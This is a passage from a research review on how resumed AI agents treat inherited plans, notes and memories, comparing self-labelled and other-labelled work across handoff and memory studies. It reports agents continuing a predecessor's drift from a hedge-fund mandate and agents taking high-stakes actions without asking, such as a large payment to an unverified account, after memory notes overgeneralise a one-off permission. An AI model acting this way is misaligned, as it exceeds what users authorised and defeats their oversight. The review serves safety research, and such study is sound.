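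All ten judges scored selections higher when they were labelled as the judge's own than when they were labelled as another model's. Compared with the unlabelled scores, six judges raised their scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for selections labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for their own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for the other model's. Replacing "another model wrote this" with an unsigned log might therefore lead GPT-5.5 to judge a note more leniently but have little effect on Claude Opus 4.7's judgement.

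The two effects are close in size, although this result appears to contradict the finding that stated authorship hardly matters. A shift of 0.43 is about 7% of the six-point range from 1 to 7, and half a point is 5% of a ten-point range. Khullar and colleagues found that wording has far less effect than position on their tasks, which is compatible with a label effect of this size.

The label effect also depends on what the judge assesses. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals scored from 1 to 10, the self label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points but lowered feasibility scores by about 0.12. Feasibility is probably the scored quality closest to what a resumed agent needs to judge about a plan. Neither task had a correct answer, and the effect could be smaller when a judge can run the code.

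### The self-correction blind spot

Spotting and fixing an error is a stricter test than giving a score. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error in one of two places. In one version, the user's message contained it, as when the user asks for 1 + 1 and adds "The answer is 3." In the other version, Tsui wrote the error into the model's own reply and let the model continue. If *P*(own) and *P*(user) are the shares of cases in which the model still reaches the right answer,

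blind spot = 1 − *P*(own) / *P*(user).

Tsui found an average blind spot of 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason before answering, on tasks from simple sums to multi-step mathematics. A model that recovers from 80% of the errors in user messages but only 28% of those in its own reply would have a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The models evidently knew enough to fix many of the errors in their own replies, since they fixed the same errors when the user appeared to have made them.

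Tsui traces the gap to training examples. In the usual collections of model answers, the median answer contains no words like "wait" or "but" that might introduce a correction, while in two collections written by reasoning models the medians are 30 and 170 such words. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, and brief training on 5,306 examples from reasoning models reduced it by 76.0%. Reasoning models had a small blind spot, and for some it was negative, meaning they recovered more often from errors in their own replies. Since most current agents run on reasoning models, the headline figure probably exaggerates the problem for them.

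Tsui planted the errors, so the figure also doesn't measure the share of its own mistakes that a model overlooks. A separate test used mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected. When these mistakes appeared in a user message, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them.

Tsui limits the conclusion to conversational role, not authorship, because an error in the model's own reply differs from one in the user's message in both role and position. To fix an error in its own reply, the model has to break off partway through. A resumed agent normally begins a new reply after reading an inherited note, however the note is labeled. The blind spot is therefore better evidence of what happens when an agent makes a mistake partway through its reasoning than of how it treats a summary.

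*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) cited Tsui's result to argue that if a model overlooks errors because they are in its own turn, reviewing the work in a new session should help. Song's reanalysis of the same data in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found little support for this. The data covered reviews of 30 items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. After Song excluded a run whose records might not be genuine model output, review in a new session had an F1 score of 28.6%, against 27.1% in the session that produced the work. F1 combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reports that are correct. The difference was not statistically significant. The reviewer in the new session also lacked the original request, so even a larger gap would have had two possible causes.

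This can be consistent with the fall in AUROC. A reviewer asked to list errors has to search for them, while a judge asked for a score can give a high one without searching. This explanation is a guess, since the two studies also used different models and material.

### Changing an earlier answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, measured how readily a model gives up an answer. They mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, and asked it which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. They then asked for a final choice in a second message, which either said that another model had agreed or disagreed with Gemma or withheld that model's answer. The other model was fictitious and had a stated accuracy. In half the conditions Gemma could see its own first answer, and in the other half the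 researchers had replaced it with "xx".

Gemma changed its first answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see that answer and 32.5% when it could not. When the other model disagreed, the rates were 39.2% with the answer visible and 85.0% with it hidden. Simple copying would not explain this, because on a separate task, picking the even number out of two, Gemma moved away from a planted wrong answer 74.5% of the time but from its own visible answer only 8.8% of the time. When its first answer was hidden, contrary advice also moved Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as far as the stated accuracy justified.

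The researchers then told the model that the visible answer came from a different model of similar size. The attachment disappeared, and the model changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. If the answer was still in the model's own turn, one sentence about its origin cancelled the effect of its position, which would be a far stronger effect of wording than Khullar and colleagues saw. A likely reason is that a patch contains evidence of its own quality, while the bare answer "b" contains none, so the model has little besides the answer's source to judge it by. By the same logic, a label should matter more for a note that gives only a conclusion than for one that includes the evidence. The login note is closer to the first kind, since it names a suspected cause without explaining why.

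Telling a model that it wrote an argument can also make it more likely to abandon a correct answer. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) gave seven models multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Whenever a model answered correctly, they showed it an argument for a wrong option, which the same model had written on instruction in another session. One version of the prompt didn't say who wrote the argument, while the other said it "was produced by you in a separate earlier session". With that statement, the models abandoned 55.7% of their correct answers on average, 7.1 percentage points more than without it. The increase was 18.7 points for Qwen3.5-4B and 7.0 for GPT-5.1, but only 0.5 for Llama 3.1 8B, which abandoned nearly every correct answer even without the statement.

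This is close to the situation of a resumed agent, because the argument stays the same and the only difference is a sentence about an earlier session. But Nikeghbal and colleagues compared a self label with no label, so the result does not show how the models would have treated an argument attributed to another model. From the added sentence, the models could also tell that they had faced the same question before and argued for a different option, which a careful reasoner could treat as grounds for doubt. The prompt did not mention that the researchers had ordered the model to argue for the wrong option. The models also ran with reasoning switched off, which may have made them easier to persuade.

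### Responsibility for a failing decision

People often put more money into a failing project if they chose it themselves, a pattern known as escalation of commitment. For inherited plans, it matters whether such an effect comes from having made the first decision or from knowing about it. One of the four studies in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) compared these two causes, though it did not fully separate them.

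In one experiment, OpenAI's o4-mini played a finance executive. In half the runs, the model chose which of two company divisions would receive $10 million. In the other half, a predecessor had already chosen. The model then learned how the funded division had performed and split a further $20 million between the two. When the funded division had done badly, the model gave it an average of $4.65 million if the model had made the first choice and $5.18 million if the predecessor had. With 500 runs in each group, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. People show the opposite pattern, giving more to a failing division when they made the first choice themselves.

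The prompts differed in more than who had made the earlier decision. The executive who made it learned that senior management was watching and that the job depended on sound judgement. The one who inherited it had just joined because management was unhappy with earlier decisions. Pressure to look sensible might explain why the first executive made slightly deeper cuts. Every version also included an earlier decision, so the study can compare being responsible for that decision with only being exposed to it, but can't measure the effect of exposure alone.

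Barkett and colleagues found strong escalation when they gave the model a long personal history with a failing division. On average, it allocated 69% of a $50 million budget to that division. But the prompt also gave the executive stock options tied to the division, a divorce and a child's tuition fees to pay, and there was no comparison group without these pressures, so the result can't be attributed to loyalty to a past decision. Another of their studies reports escalation in 99.2% of discussions between two equal agents, but it did not vary who had made the first decision. Its averages are also inconsistent, because two groups of almost equal size with mean ratios of 0.462 and 0.992 can't have an overall mean of 0.487.

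In a later test, *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120b. Mentioning an earlier investment changed the model's choices by at most 1.9 percentage points in any of 12 conditions, compared with about 35 points in people. The scenarios stated that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping would be cheaper. An agent that inherits a mistaken note rarely gets such a warning, so it would first have to discover that the plan was failing.

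### From a rating to an action

An agent's rating of earlier work doesn't necessarily determine whether it continues the plan. The login agent could rate its time-zone diagnosis 8 out of 10 and still look for evidence before editing session.py. It could also rate the diagnosis 4 out of 10 and make the edit anyway, because the wrapper includes an instruction to build on the earlier work. Even when ratings do guide action, a shift matters only if it crosses the threshold at which the agent acts. A rise from 6.2 to 6.7 would change the outcome if the threshold were 6.5, but not if it were 5.

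The approvals of insecure patches come closest to a decision, but the model gave only a verdict and did no further work on the code. An agent that continues a task also gets feedback. If users still can't stay logged in after the edit, the failed test may lead it to correct a judgement that was too lenient. Leniency could therefore waste a few steps in one task and cause lasting damage in another, such as one that involves sending a confidential email. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) measured what agents did instead of how they rated the work. They detected no difference in strategy changes between searches described as the agent's own and the same searches described as a previous assistant's.

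## Whether the framing changes if a resumed agent follows the earlier plan

Xiao and Yu's null result is unusual because it concerns what agents did after reading about earlier work. Most experiments on inherited work change the label along with something else, such as the amount of text, its place in the input, or the model that wrote it. No published study appears to have given a resumed agent one fixed plan, changed only whether the plan was attributed to "I", "you" or "another agent", and counted how often the agent followed it. The closest evidence is one experiment that changes only the label but involves no agent, and several agent experiments that also change other things.

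### One planted answer, three authors

In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, each with a scale from 1 (strongly prefer option A) to 7 (strongly prefer option B). They recorded each model's preferred answer, then presented the dilemma again with a different answer planted in the prompt. They described the planted answer as one given previously by the model itself, the user, or another AI. They counted a model as committed if it now gave the planted answer a higher probability than its original preference. The table gives the percentage of trials in which that happened.

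| Model | "Your" answer | The user's | Another AI's | Own minus other AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.0 | 44.1 | 17.2 | 73.8 |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 38.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.2 | 60.8 | 48.8 | 31.4 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 40.7 | 12.8 | 13.9 | 26.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.2 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 12.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20.3 | 14.1 | 10.3 | 10.0 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17.6 | 17.6 | 10.2 | 7.4 |
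| GPT-5.4 | 13.2 | 10.7 | 7.9 | 5.3 |

The last column shows the framing effect as defined earlier, but for an answer instead of a plan. The effect is positive for all eight models, though much smaller in most of the newer ones.

On 20 of the dilemmas, Wang and Koch also tried an unsigned version, "An earlier response to this question was: X." GPT-4o committed in 10.8% of those trials, compared with 12.9% when the answer was labeled as another AI's and 80.6% when it was labeled as GPT-4o's own. Qwen-3.7-Max showed the same pattern, so the self label accounts for the whole effect in these two models. By contrast, GPT-5.4-mini committed about as often to an unsigned answer (23.3%) as to one labeled as its own (19.2%), and less often to one labeled as another AI's (7.5%).

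In the five newer models, an instruction mattered more than authorship. GPT-5.4 committed to the planted position in 84.8% of trials when the prompt named no author and asked the model to "consider" it, against 12.4% when the prompt called it the model's previous answer. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 53.8% and 18.6%. An instruction to build on the earlier work, such as the one in Codex's wrapper, could easily have more effect than whom the wrapper names as the author.

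Wang and Koch then argued for the model's original preference. In seven of the models, between 26% and 47% of the commitments survived, and the supposed source of the planted answer no longer made a detectable difference. If agents behave the same way, framing an old plan as the agent's own would affect whether the agent starts on it more than whether it persists after a failed test.

Wang and Koch's findings may well not carry over to a resumed agent. They tested models on moral dilemmas, which have no correct answer. The planted position came without reasons, and the models could not check anything. Most of the models also had no room to reason, because Wang and Koch read their answers from first-token probabilities. Another of their findings, that models resist positions far from their own, mostly disappeared on a small set of factual questions, and whether session.py stores times in UTC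 is also a factual question.

### The same history as conversation turns or as a log file

The most suggestive comparison in agents comes from *AgentBaton* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which had one model start a task and another finish it. To set up each handoff, the researchers replayed the first model's recorded actions up to 30% or 75% of its run, so the receiving model found the same files under every condition. They then passed on the history in one of two ways.

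In the first setup, the receiving model got the earlier conversation with its message roles intact, so the other model's replies and tool calls appeared where its own would have been. In the second setup, the receiving model began a new session with the original task and the path to a log file containing one record per turn. The prompt described the file's format and included an instruction to look at the last records first.

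The weaker model was Qwen3.8-27B, and the stronger ones were GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on DeepSWE v1.1, a set of 113 long software tasks.

| Handoff | Conversation, 30% | Log, 30% | Conversation, 75% | Log, 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen to GLM | 51.3 | 62.8 | 38.9 | 53.1 |
| Qwen to Kimi | 47.8 | 62.0 | 37.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen to GPT | 73.5 | 70.8 | 58.4 | 67.3 |
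| GLM to Qwen | 61.1 | 54.9 | 62.8 | 59.3 |
| Kimi to Qwen | 69.9 | 56.6 | 76.1 | 76.1 |
| GPT to Qwen | 54.9 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 67.3 |

If we include a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, scores were higher with the log in 10 of the 12 weak-to-strong comparisons, with one tie. In the 12 strong-to-weak comparisons, scores were higher with the conversation in 8, also with one tie. Many of the gaps are too small to mean much, since one task on DeepSWE is worth almost a percentage point, but the 14-point gap for Qwen to Kimi at 30% comes to 16 tasks.

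Models may follow a history more closely when it appears in their own turns. This would hurt a strong model that inherits a weak model's mistakes and help a weak model that inherits good work, which is roughly the pattern in the table. But the two methods differ in more than the apparent author, and at least three other explanations are worth considering.

Context length is the most obvious explanation. The conversation version puts the whole history in front of the model at every step, and long inputs can make models less accurate. They also cost more. When Kimi continued at 30%, the average bill came to $7.77 per task with the conversation and $4.45 with the log. But length alone doesn't easily explain the reversal, because Qwen also had to carry a long history when it took over from GLM or Kimi, and it usually did better with the conversation.

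Selective reading explains the reversal much better. A model with a log file chooses what to open, so a strong model may pick out the useful records and skip the dead ends, while a weaker one may miss something it needed. The instruction to begin at the end also directs the model to the current state of the work rather than the early reasoning behind it. Selective reading predicts the same pattern as the self-frame explanation, and the results don't distinguish between the two.

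Missing reasoning might explain the mixed results for GPT-5.6 Sol. Li and colleagues suggest that Sol's conversation turns gave Qwen less information because Sol doesn't reveal its full reasoning. Their later runs, in which a small trained model chose when to hand off, support this only partly. When Sol went first, both receiving models scored about 5 points higher on DeepSWE with the log than with the conversation, but 2 to 3 points lower on Terminal-Bench. Missing reasoning also doesn't explain the weak-to-strong results, because Qwen is an open model and its reasoning can be passed on.

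An experimenter could fairly easily separate the effect of the self frame from the effect of selective reading by keeping the history in a log file in both conditions and changing one line of the prompt, from "your log from earlier in this task" to "another agent's log".

### Summaries attributed to a previous agent

A second handoff study helps with the question of length. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) switched models partway through each of the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified. It paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger Sol. The edited files always carried over, but the account of the earlier work varied. One version was the full history, with no notice that the model had changed. Two others were summaries, one written by the outgoing model and one by the receiving model, under the heading "a summary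 of a previous agent's work on this task". The last said only that a previous agent had worked on the task.

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over seven switch points.

| What the receiving model got | Haiku to Opus | Luna to Sol | Opus to Haiku | Sol to Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, no notice | 69.2 | 67.5 | 65.6 | 81.0 |
| Summary by the outgoing model | 71.8 | 68.8 | 66.8 | 79.8 |
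| Summary by the receiving model | 69.6 | 68.8 | 63.7 | 80.4 |
| No account | 72.4 | 79.7 | 60.9 | 75.4 |

Replacing the full history with a summary changes the label, the length and the level of detail together, yet it never changed the success rate by more than 2.6 points. The context did become much shorter, and each of Opus's steps cost 2.2 times as much with the full history as with Haiku's summary. So length was probably not the main reason the stronger models did poorly here. A strong effect of the label should also have shown up, unless the loss of detail cancelled it.

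The bottom row is a cleaner comparison for the summaries because both mention a previous agent. Sol solved 79.7% of tasks with no account of Luna's work and 68.8% with a summary of it. Telling Sol that the account came from another agent did not stop it from being misled. Some of the gain without an account may come from investigating afresh, since that version also told Sol to continue solving the task, and Sol took more steps. Removing Haiku's account helped Opus much less. When the weaker models continued the stronger models' work under the same attribution, both did better with an account of that work than without one.

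The two kinds of summary also allow a rough test of whether models work better from text they wrote themselves. The receiving model's own summary did worse in both Claude handoffs, tied in one GPT handoff, and was 0.6 points ahead in the other. The summaries also differed in content, so these results can't rule out a small benefit. Ganz and colleagues ran each task only once per configuration, so gaps of two or three points are also weak evidence.

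### Playing eight games or reading about them

An agent that did the earlier work might understand it better than a newcomer with the same information, or it might be more attached to its early guesses. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) tested something close to this with 56 small text games, each scored from 0 to 5, whose rules the player has to discover. In one condition, a single agent played eight rounds of a game in one conversation. In the other, eight fresh agents played one round each, and every newcomer first received the full record of the earlier rounds. Both conditions used the same starting situations in the same order.

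The record contained every screen and action, but not the earlier player's reasoning. The single agent kept everything it had seen and said. The two conditions therefore differ in apparent author, format and available reasoning all at once.

Liu also measured the effect of repeated summarising on marks, using chains in which each agent inherited only a note of at most 300 characters. In one chain, the writer of the note could consult the full record of all earlier rounds, while in the other, the writer had only the previous note and a single round of play. The table gives average differences in marks over the last four rounds, with 95% intervals.

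| Model | Advantage of having played over having read the record | Loss from repeated summarising |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-terra | 0.30 (−0.25 to 0.84) | 0.81 (0.23 to 1.38) |
| gpt-6.1-sol | −0.05 (−0.57 to 0.53) | 1.82 (1.16 to 2.42) |
| gpt-6-astra | −0.49 (−1.00 to −0.01) | 1.08 (0.40 to 1.84) |

None of the three models clearly benefited from having played the earlier rounds itself. gpt-6-astra's fresh agents did slightly better than those that had played, though the interval for the difference only just excludes zero. The fresh agents could have held early guesses more loosely, or they could equally have been better off without pages of old reasoning. The intervals for the other two models are wide enough to include an advantage of half a mark for the agent that had played, and gpt-6.1-sol's also includes a disadvantage of that size.

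These figures come from the ten games per model in which the single agent most outscored an ordinary chain of notes. This selection favours games in which the single agent was lucky and the chain unlucky, so it probably inflates both columns. That strengthens the result in the first column, because the single agent had no clear advantage even in these games. For the second column, a fairer figure comes from all 56 games, where access to the record raised gpt-6.1-sol's score by 0.39 marks (0.15 to 0.64).

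Liu measured what agents learned, not whether they followed a plan, but the results do show how agents handled inherited mistakes. When a note contained a false rule, gpt-6.1-sol repeated it in the next note 60% of the time and corrected it 16% of the time. gpt-6-astra repeated it 49% of the time and corrected it 20% of the time. The writers had addressed their notes to "the next player", so they were openly writing for someone else. However, false rules were rare, and a single round may not have given the reader any reason to doubt them.

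### Taking over a predecessor's drift

Agents can inherit a goal as well as a belief. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), an agent manages a hedge fund's portfolio, and the system prompt tells it to maximise profits and ignore emissions. Messages from the fund's stakeholders push it the other way. The researchers measured drift as

drift = ½ − ½ (*A* − *M*)/*T*,

where *A* is the money in stocks that suit the stated goal, *M* is the money in stocks that go against it, and *T* is the total budget. An agent with $7 million in the first kind and $3 million in the second has a drift of 0.3.

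GPT-4o-mini drifted under the pressure. The newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, hardly drifted over 30 steps when they managed the fund from the start. The researchers then gave each newer model the history of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, presented as the preceding 30 steps, and had the model continue for 10 more. They repeated this ten times per model.

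Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning continued the drift and generally made it worse. In one run, Qwen wrote that a green energy stock was "reinforcing our commitment to sustainability and renewable energy", a commitment that only GPT-4o-mini had made. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually named the correct goal but pursued it badly. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently. Menon and colleagues report average drift over time, not the share of runs in which each model continued the drift.

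In a harder version, the fund had to cut emissions first and then switch to profit. GPT-4o-mini ran the fund for the 32-step first phase and 10 steps after it. Of the models that took over, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within 10 steps.

Part of this drift comes from leftover holdings rather than from following the earlier plan. Several models put each quarter's new money into the right stocks but never sold the ones GPT-4o-mini had bought, and the measure counts those holdings. When the prompt said explicitly that existing investments were part of the budget, GPT-5-mini went from struggling to recovering every time. Similarly, an agent resuming the login repair might reject the time-zone theory and investigate something else, but leave the earlier run's mistaken edit in session.py.

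The researchers suspected that agents would be influenced even more by their own history than by another model's, but they tested this with an explicit change of goal instead of gradual drift. A model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the system prompt changed to demand low emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning continued to pursue profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched, as did Claude with reasoning, which wrote in one run, "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!" Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning therefore dropped its own earlier goal, although it had continued GPT-4o-mini's drift. This doesn't fit a simple pattern of models following their own history more closely, but an explicit new goal is also much easier to notice than gradual drift.

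No version told the receiving model that a different agent had managed the fund, so the study can't show whether saying so would have helped. The effect also depends on the task. In a hospital simulation with five runs per condition, most models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o-mini, and only Qwen3-235B kept much of the drift that had built up under pressure.

### Notes presented as evidence to verify

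Some prompts attribute inherited memory to another author and also ask for scrutiny. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted an agent at 181 points across 75 software repairs and had a successor finish the work. The successor always had the original request and the current files. Depending on the condition, it also received the full event log, a prose summary, a structured note with fixed fields for things like the latest test result and remaining uncertainties, or nothing more. Every version of the prompt mentioned a previous agent and told the successor to treat the details as "historical notes from the previous agent, not ground truth".

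Despite the warning, the successors made good use of the notes. With a log or notes, the median number of actions and tool results fell by 20% to 59%, depending on the model and the format, and the number of prompt tokens fell by 42% to 63%. Success rates improved less. When Qwen3.6-27B took over from another run of the same model, it solved 46.4% of the tasks with the files alone, 52.5% with the log, 51.4% with the summary and 50.8% with the structured note. The gains from the summary and the structured note were too small to distinguish from chance. Devstral Small 2, which did worst with the files alone, gained 9 to 15 percentage points.

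Fewer steps could mean that the successor knew where to look, or that it skipped checks it should have made. KC and Budathoki read the transcripts and found that some successors had trusted the previous agent's interpretation and kept going down an unproductive path, even though the prompt had told them to verify the interpretation.

The overall success rate also combines two situations. At 61 of the 181 points, the files already contained a correct fix, and the successor only had to leave it alone. Qwen did so 88.5% of the time with the files alone and 95.1% with structured notes. At the 110 points where the repair was unfinished, its success rate rose from 23.6% to 26.4% with the notes. Following the previous agent is the right policy in the first situation but risky in the second, so a study of framing should report them separately.

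The prompt included the same warning every time, so the experiment doesn't show what effect the warning had. Adding a version describing the notes as the agent's own, and another without the request to verify them, would test the effects of both the framing and the request.

### Telling adoption from coincidence

Success rates are a poor measure of whether an agent followed an earlier plan, because it can solve a task by ignoring a bad plan or fail after following a good one. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) scores two steps separately. Its benchmark, HSC-Bench, has 300 tasks in which the receiving model must find the code relevant to a problem and 739 in which it must continue from earlier decisions and completed work. In some of these continuation tasks, for instance, an earlier agent has already updated a customer's address, and the scoring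 checks whether the new model reports the update as done and whether it avoids repeating it.

A model that gets better at finding relevant code doesn't always get better at continuing the work. The researchers gave six models either the end of the old transcript or a structured account of the same length. The structured account helped every model find relevant code. It also raised the average continuation score of five models, but lowered Kimi K2's from 82.8 to 79.5 out of 100. The experiment didn't test the effect of labeling the memory as self-written or externally supplied, and in the file-work tasks the models only wrote progress reports and edited nothing. Checking the report against the tool calls is still the right approach for an adoption test.

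*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) justifies relying on the tool calls on the grounds that an agent writes its own plan and final report, while the harness records what the agent did.

Even a matching action doesn't prove that the note caused it. An agent that reads session.py may notice the local time for itself. *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) addresses this problem with a method called MemUse, which first identifies which stored text reached the model and what the model could already see. A judge model then reads the rest of the run and rates whether the text was relevant, accurate and new, whether it influenced later actions, and what those actions led to. If the agent had already stated the time-zone theory before it opened the note, MemUse would not credit the note with the edit.

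Xu and colleagues applied this to 8,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three memory systems. Acting on a memory entry usually helped, even though the success rates with memory were all within 0.4 points of the rate without it. Most entries were irrelevant, and agents left between 51% and 80% of the relevant ones unused, depending on the system. Of the runs with helpful use, 23.2% still failed, and 5 of the 16 with harmful use still succeeded.

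MemUse describes what happened in a run, but an experimenter also needs runs with no note to establish what the agent would have done without it. Suppose 45% of agents convert the expiry to UTC without being told to. If 60% do so under "you wrote this earlier", the note is responsible for at most about 15 points. The difference between two labels is still a fair measure of framing, because the 45% baseline is the same for both, but the label has less room to change the result. Including an odd detail in the plan avoids most of this problem. Few agents would decide on their own to store the expiry as minutes since 1 March 2020, so those that do almost certainly took it from the note.

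Knowing whether the agent noticed the label would also help. *XYEval* (2026), a study of how agents respond to bad advice, uses a model to find passages in an agent's reasoning where the agent claims an idea as its own or credits the user. A framing experiment could add a category for ideas credited to a previous agent. If the reasoning never mentions who wrote the plan, that would be weak evidence that the agent missed the label, since models seldom comment on authorship unless asked.

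### How many runs a direct test would need

Suppose agents adopt the plan in 60% of runs under "you wrote this earlier" and 50% under "another agent wrote this". For a test at the usual 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of independent runs needed under each label is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

With *p*₁ = 0.6 and *p*₂ = 0.5, this is 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385. A slightly more accurate formula gives 388, so a sensible target is about 390 runs per label, or 780 in all. Adding an unsigned version would bring the total to 1,170.

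The number of runs needed depends heavily on the size of the effect. If agents adopted the plan in 55% of runs instead of 60%, the experiment would need about 1,560 runs per label. The moral dilemmas give some idea of the range. About 40 trials per label would be enough to detect a gap as large as Qwen-3.7-Max's, while detecting one the size of GPT-5.4's would take more than 500.

Repeating the same few tasks does not solve this, because four runs of one repair tend to turn out alike and so provide less information than runs of four different repairs. If each task were run four times and the correlation between its runs were 0.3, each label would need 390 × (1 + 3 × 0.3), or about 740 runs, spread over about 185 tasks.

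Pairing the runs can reduce the number needed. The experimenter restores the same saved workspace twice, runs it once under each label, and looks only at the pairs in which one run follows the plan and the other doesn't. If only the self-labeled run follows the plan in 15% of pairs, only the other run does in 5%, and the two agree in the rest, about 155 pairs are enough. The size of the reduction depends on how consistent the agent is. If two runs from the same workspace agreed no more often than chance, the experiment would need about 390 pairs again.

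## How a note turns a user's request into the agent's standing rule

Inherited notes also record what users wanted, and an agent can carry an old request into a new task, just as it can carry over an old plan. Suppose that during the login repair the agent asks before deleting a temporary file, and the user replies, "Go ahead, no need to check with me." The agent might save this as "The user doesn't want to be asked before changes." This note still mentions the user but leaves out the login repair and the temporary file. A shorter version, "Make changes without asking", also leaves out the user, so it looks like the agent's own policy.

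Sometimes the loss does no harm. A user who says "always use pnpm, not npm" has stated a standing rule, and a note can leave out the rest. The loss causes problems when the agent applies a request meant for one task to another. Attackers can also plant false memories in an agent, but most of the experiments below involve no attacker.

### Permission to skip a question

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac et al., 2026) tested how a remark like "no need to check with me" affects an agent's later work. The agent first started one of 20 minor chores for a developer, such as deleting a to-do file or revoking an unused access token. When it asked for confirmation, the user told it not to bother, in one of six wordings. The agent finished the chore and saved a note with its memory tool. In a new session, the researchers then gave the agent that note, the transcript of the chore, or neither.

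A model judge rated the stakes of the new tasks at a median of 9 out of 10, compared with 2 for the chores. In 200 of the new scenarios, the agent could find a reason to consult the user by looking at what it was about to change. Liang and colleagues counted an action as unsafe if the agent took it without asking.

In one scenario, the user asks the agent to apply the month-end payment settings, which would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the unsafe action in none of ten runs without memory, but in all ten when it had a note from an earlier task of deleting some benchmark results. The note included the words "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions".

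The table gives the percentage of runs with an unsafe action for the five Claude models, with 100 scenarios of each kind.

| Model | Everyday life: no memory | Transcript | Note | Coding: no memory | Transcript | Note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4 | 33.7 | 79.0 | 0.6 | 33.2 | 81.3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.6 | 22.6 | 57.6 | 0.4 | 11.4 | 49.4 |
| Sonnet 5 | 10.9 | 13.7 | 39.1 | 5.5 | 9.0 | 38.3 |
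| Opus 4.8 | 1.3 | 17.0 | 16.1 | 1.3 | 14.5 | 15.2 |
| Fable 5 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 5.0 |

The chores all involved coding, but the notes did about as much damage in everyday tasks, such as cancelling a care visit. Notes did much more damage than transcripts for three of the models and about the same amount for Opus 4.8. Neither had much effect on Fable 5.

### Losing the scope in writing or in reading

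An agent can overgeneralise when it writes a memory or when it later acts on one. Liang and colleagues distinguish the two using sets of situations. The user's request in the original session *H* applies in the set sc(*H*), and the wording of the resulting memory *m* covers the set sc(*m*). The agent has overgeneralised in writing if sc(*m*) includes situations outside sc(*H*).

Suppose the agent acts on the memory in a situation *x* that lies outside sc(*H*). If *x* is in sc(*m*), the agent is following an overbroad note. If *x* is also outside sc(*m*), the agent has made a reading error by applying the memory more broadly than its text supports. A transcript is the session itself, so sc(*m*) = sc(*H*), and any unsafe action it leads to is a reading error. Sonnet 4.6 therefore made reading errors in about a third of its transcript runs.

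Errors in writing the notes were even more common. A model judge compared 599 notes with the instructions behind them on a five-level scale, from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission for irreversible actions affecting other people. It rated 93.0% of the notes as broader than the instruction, by about two levels on average. In another version of the experiment, the user said only "you should prioritize speed here", and just 32 of 575 notes limited the priority to that task.

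The system prompt's reminder to write a note about the user "to help them in future sessions" probably contributed, since that wording encourages the agent to record a lasting preference. Liang and colleagues did not try asking for a plain record of the session. But the reminder can't be the whole explanation, because only 15% of GPT-5.6's permission notes stated a standing rule under the same procedure, compared with 69% to 94% for the Claude models. GPT-5.6's narrower notes still raised its rate of unsafe actions.

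A note's wording was a poor predictor of its effect. Notes in the lowest three levels led to unsafe actions in 79.1% of runs, compared with 86.0% for notes in the highest level. A reviewer who searched an agent's memory for sweeping language would therefore miss many of the notes that lead to unsafe actions.

On some tasks, notes led to no more unsafe actions than transcripts did. In 47 of the scenarios, the agent had to apply a batch of decisions marked as reviewed, one of which was harmful. One batch of disability assessments, for example, listed a blind claimant's status as unconfirmed because the request for evidence had gone out in a format he couldn't read. Sonnet 4.6 took the unsafe action in about 83% of runs with either kind of memory, and both Opus models took it slightly more often with transcripts than with notes. On the 153 scenarios with a single item, notes led to 4 to 20 times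 as many unsafe actions as transcripts for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Liang and colleagues can't yet explain the difference. The word "reviewed" can't cause the unsafe actions on its own, since Sonnet 4.6 almost never acted unsafely without memory.

### A repair habit and a request for kindness

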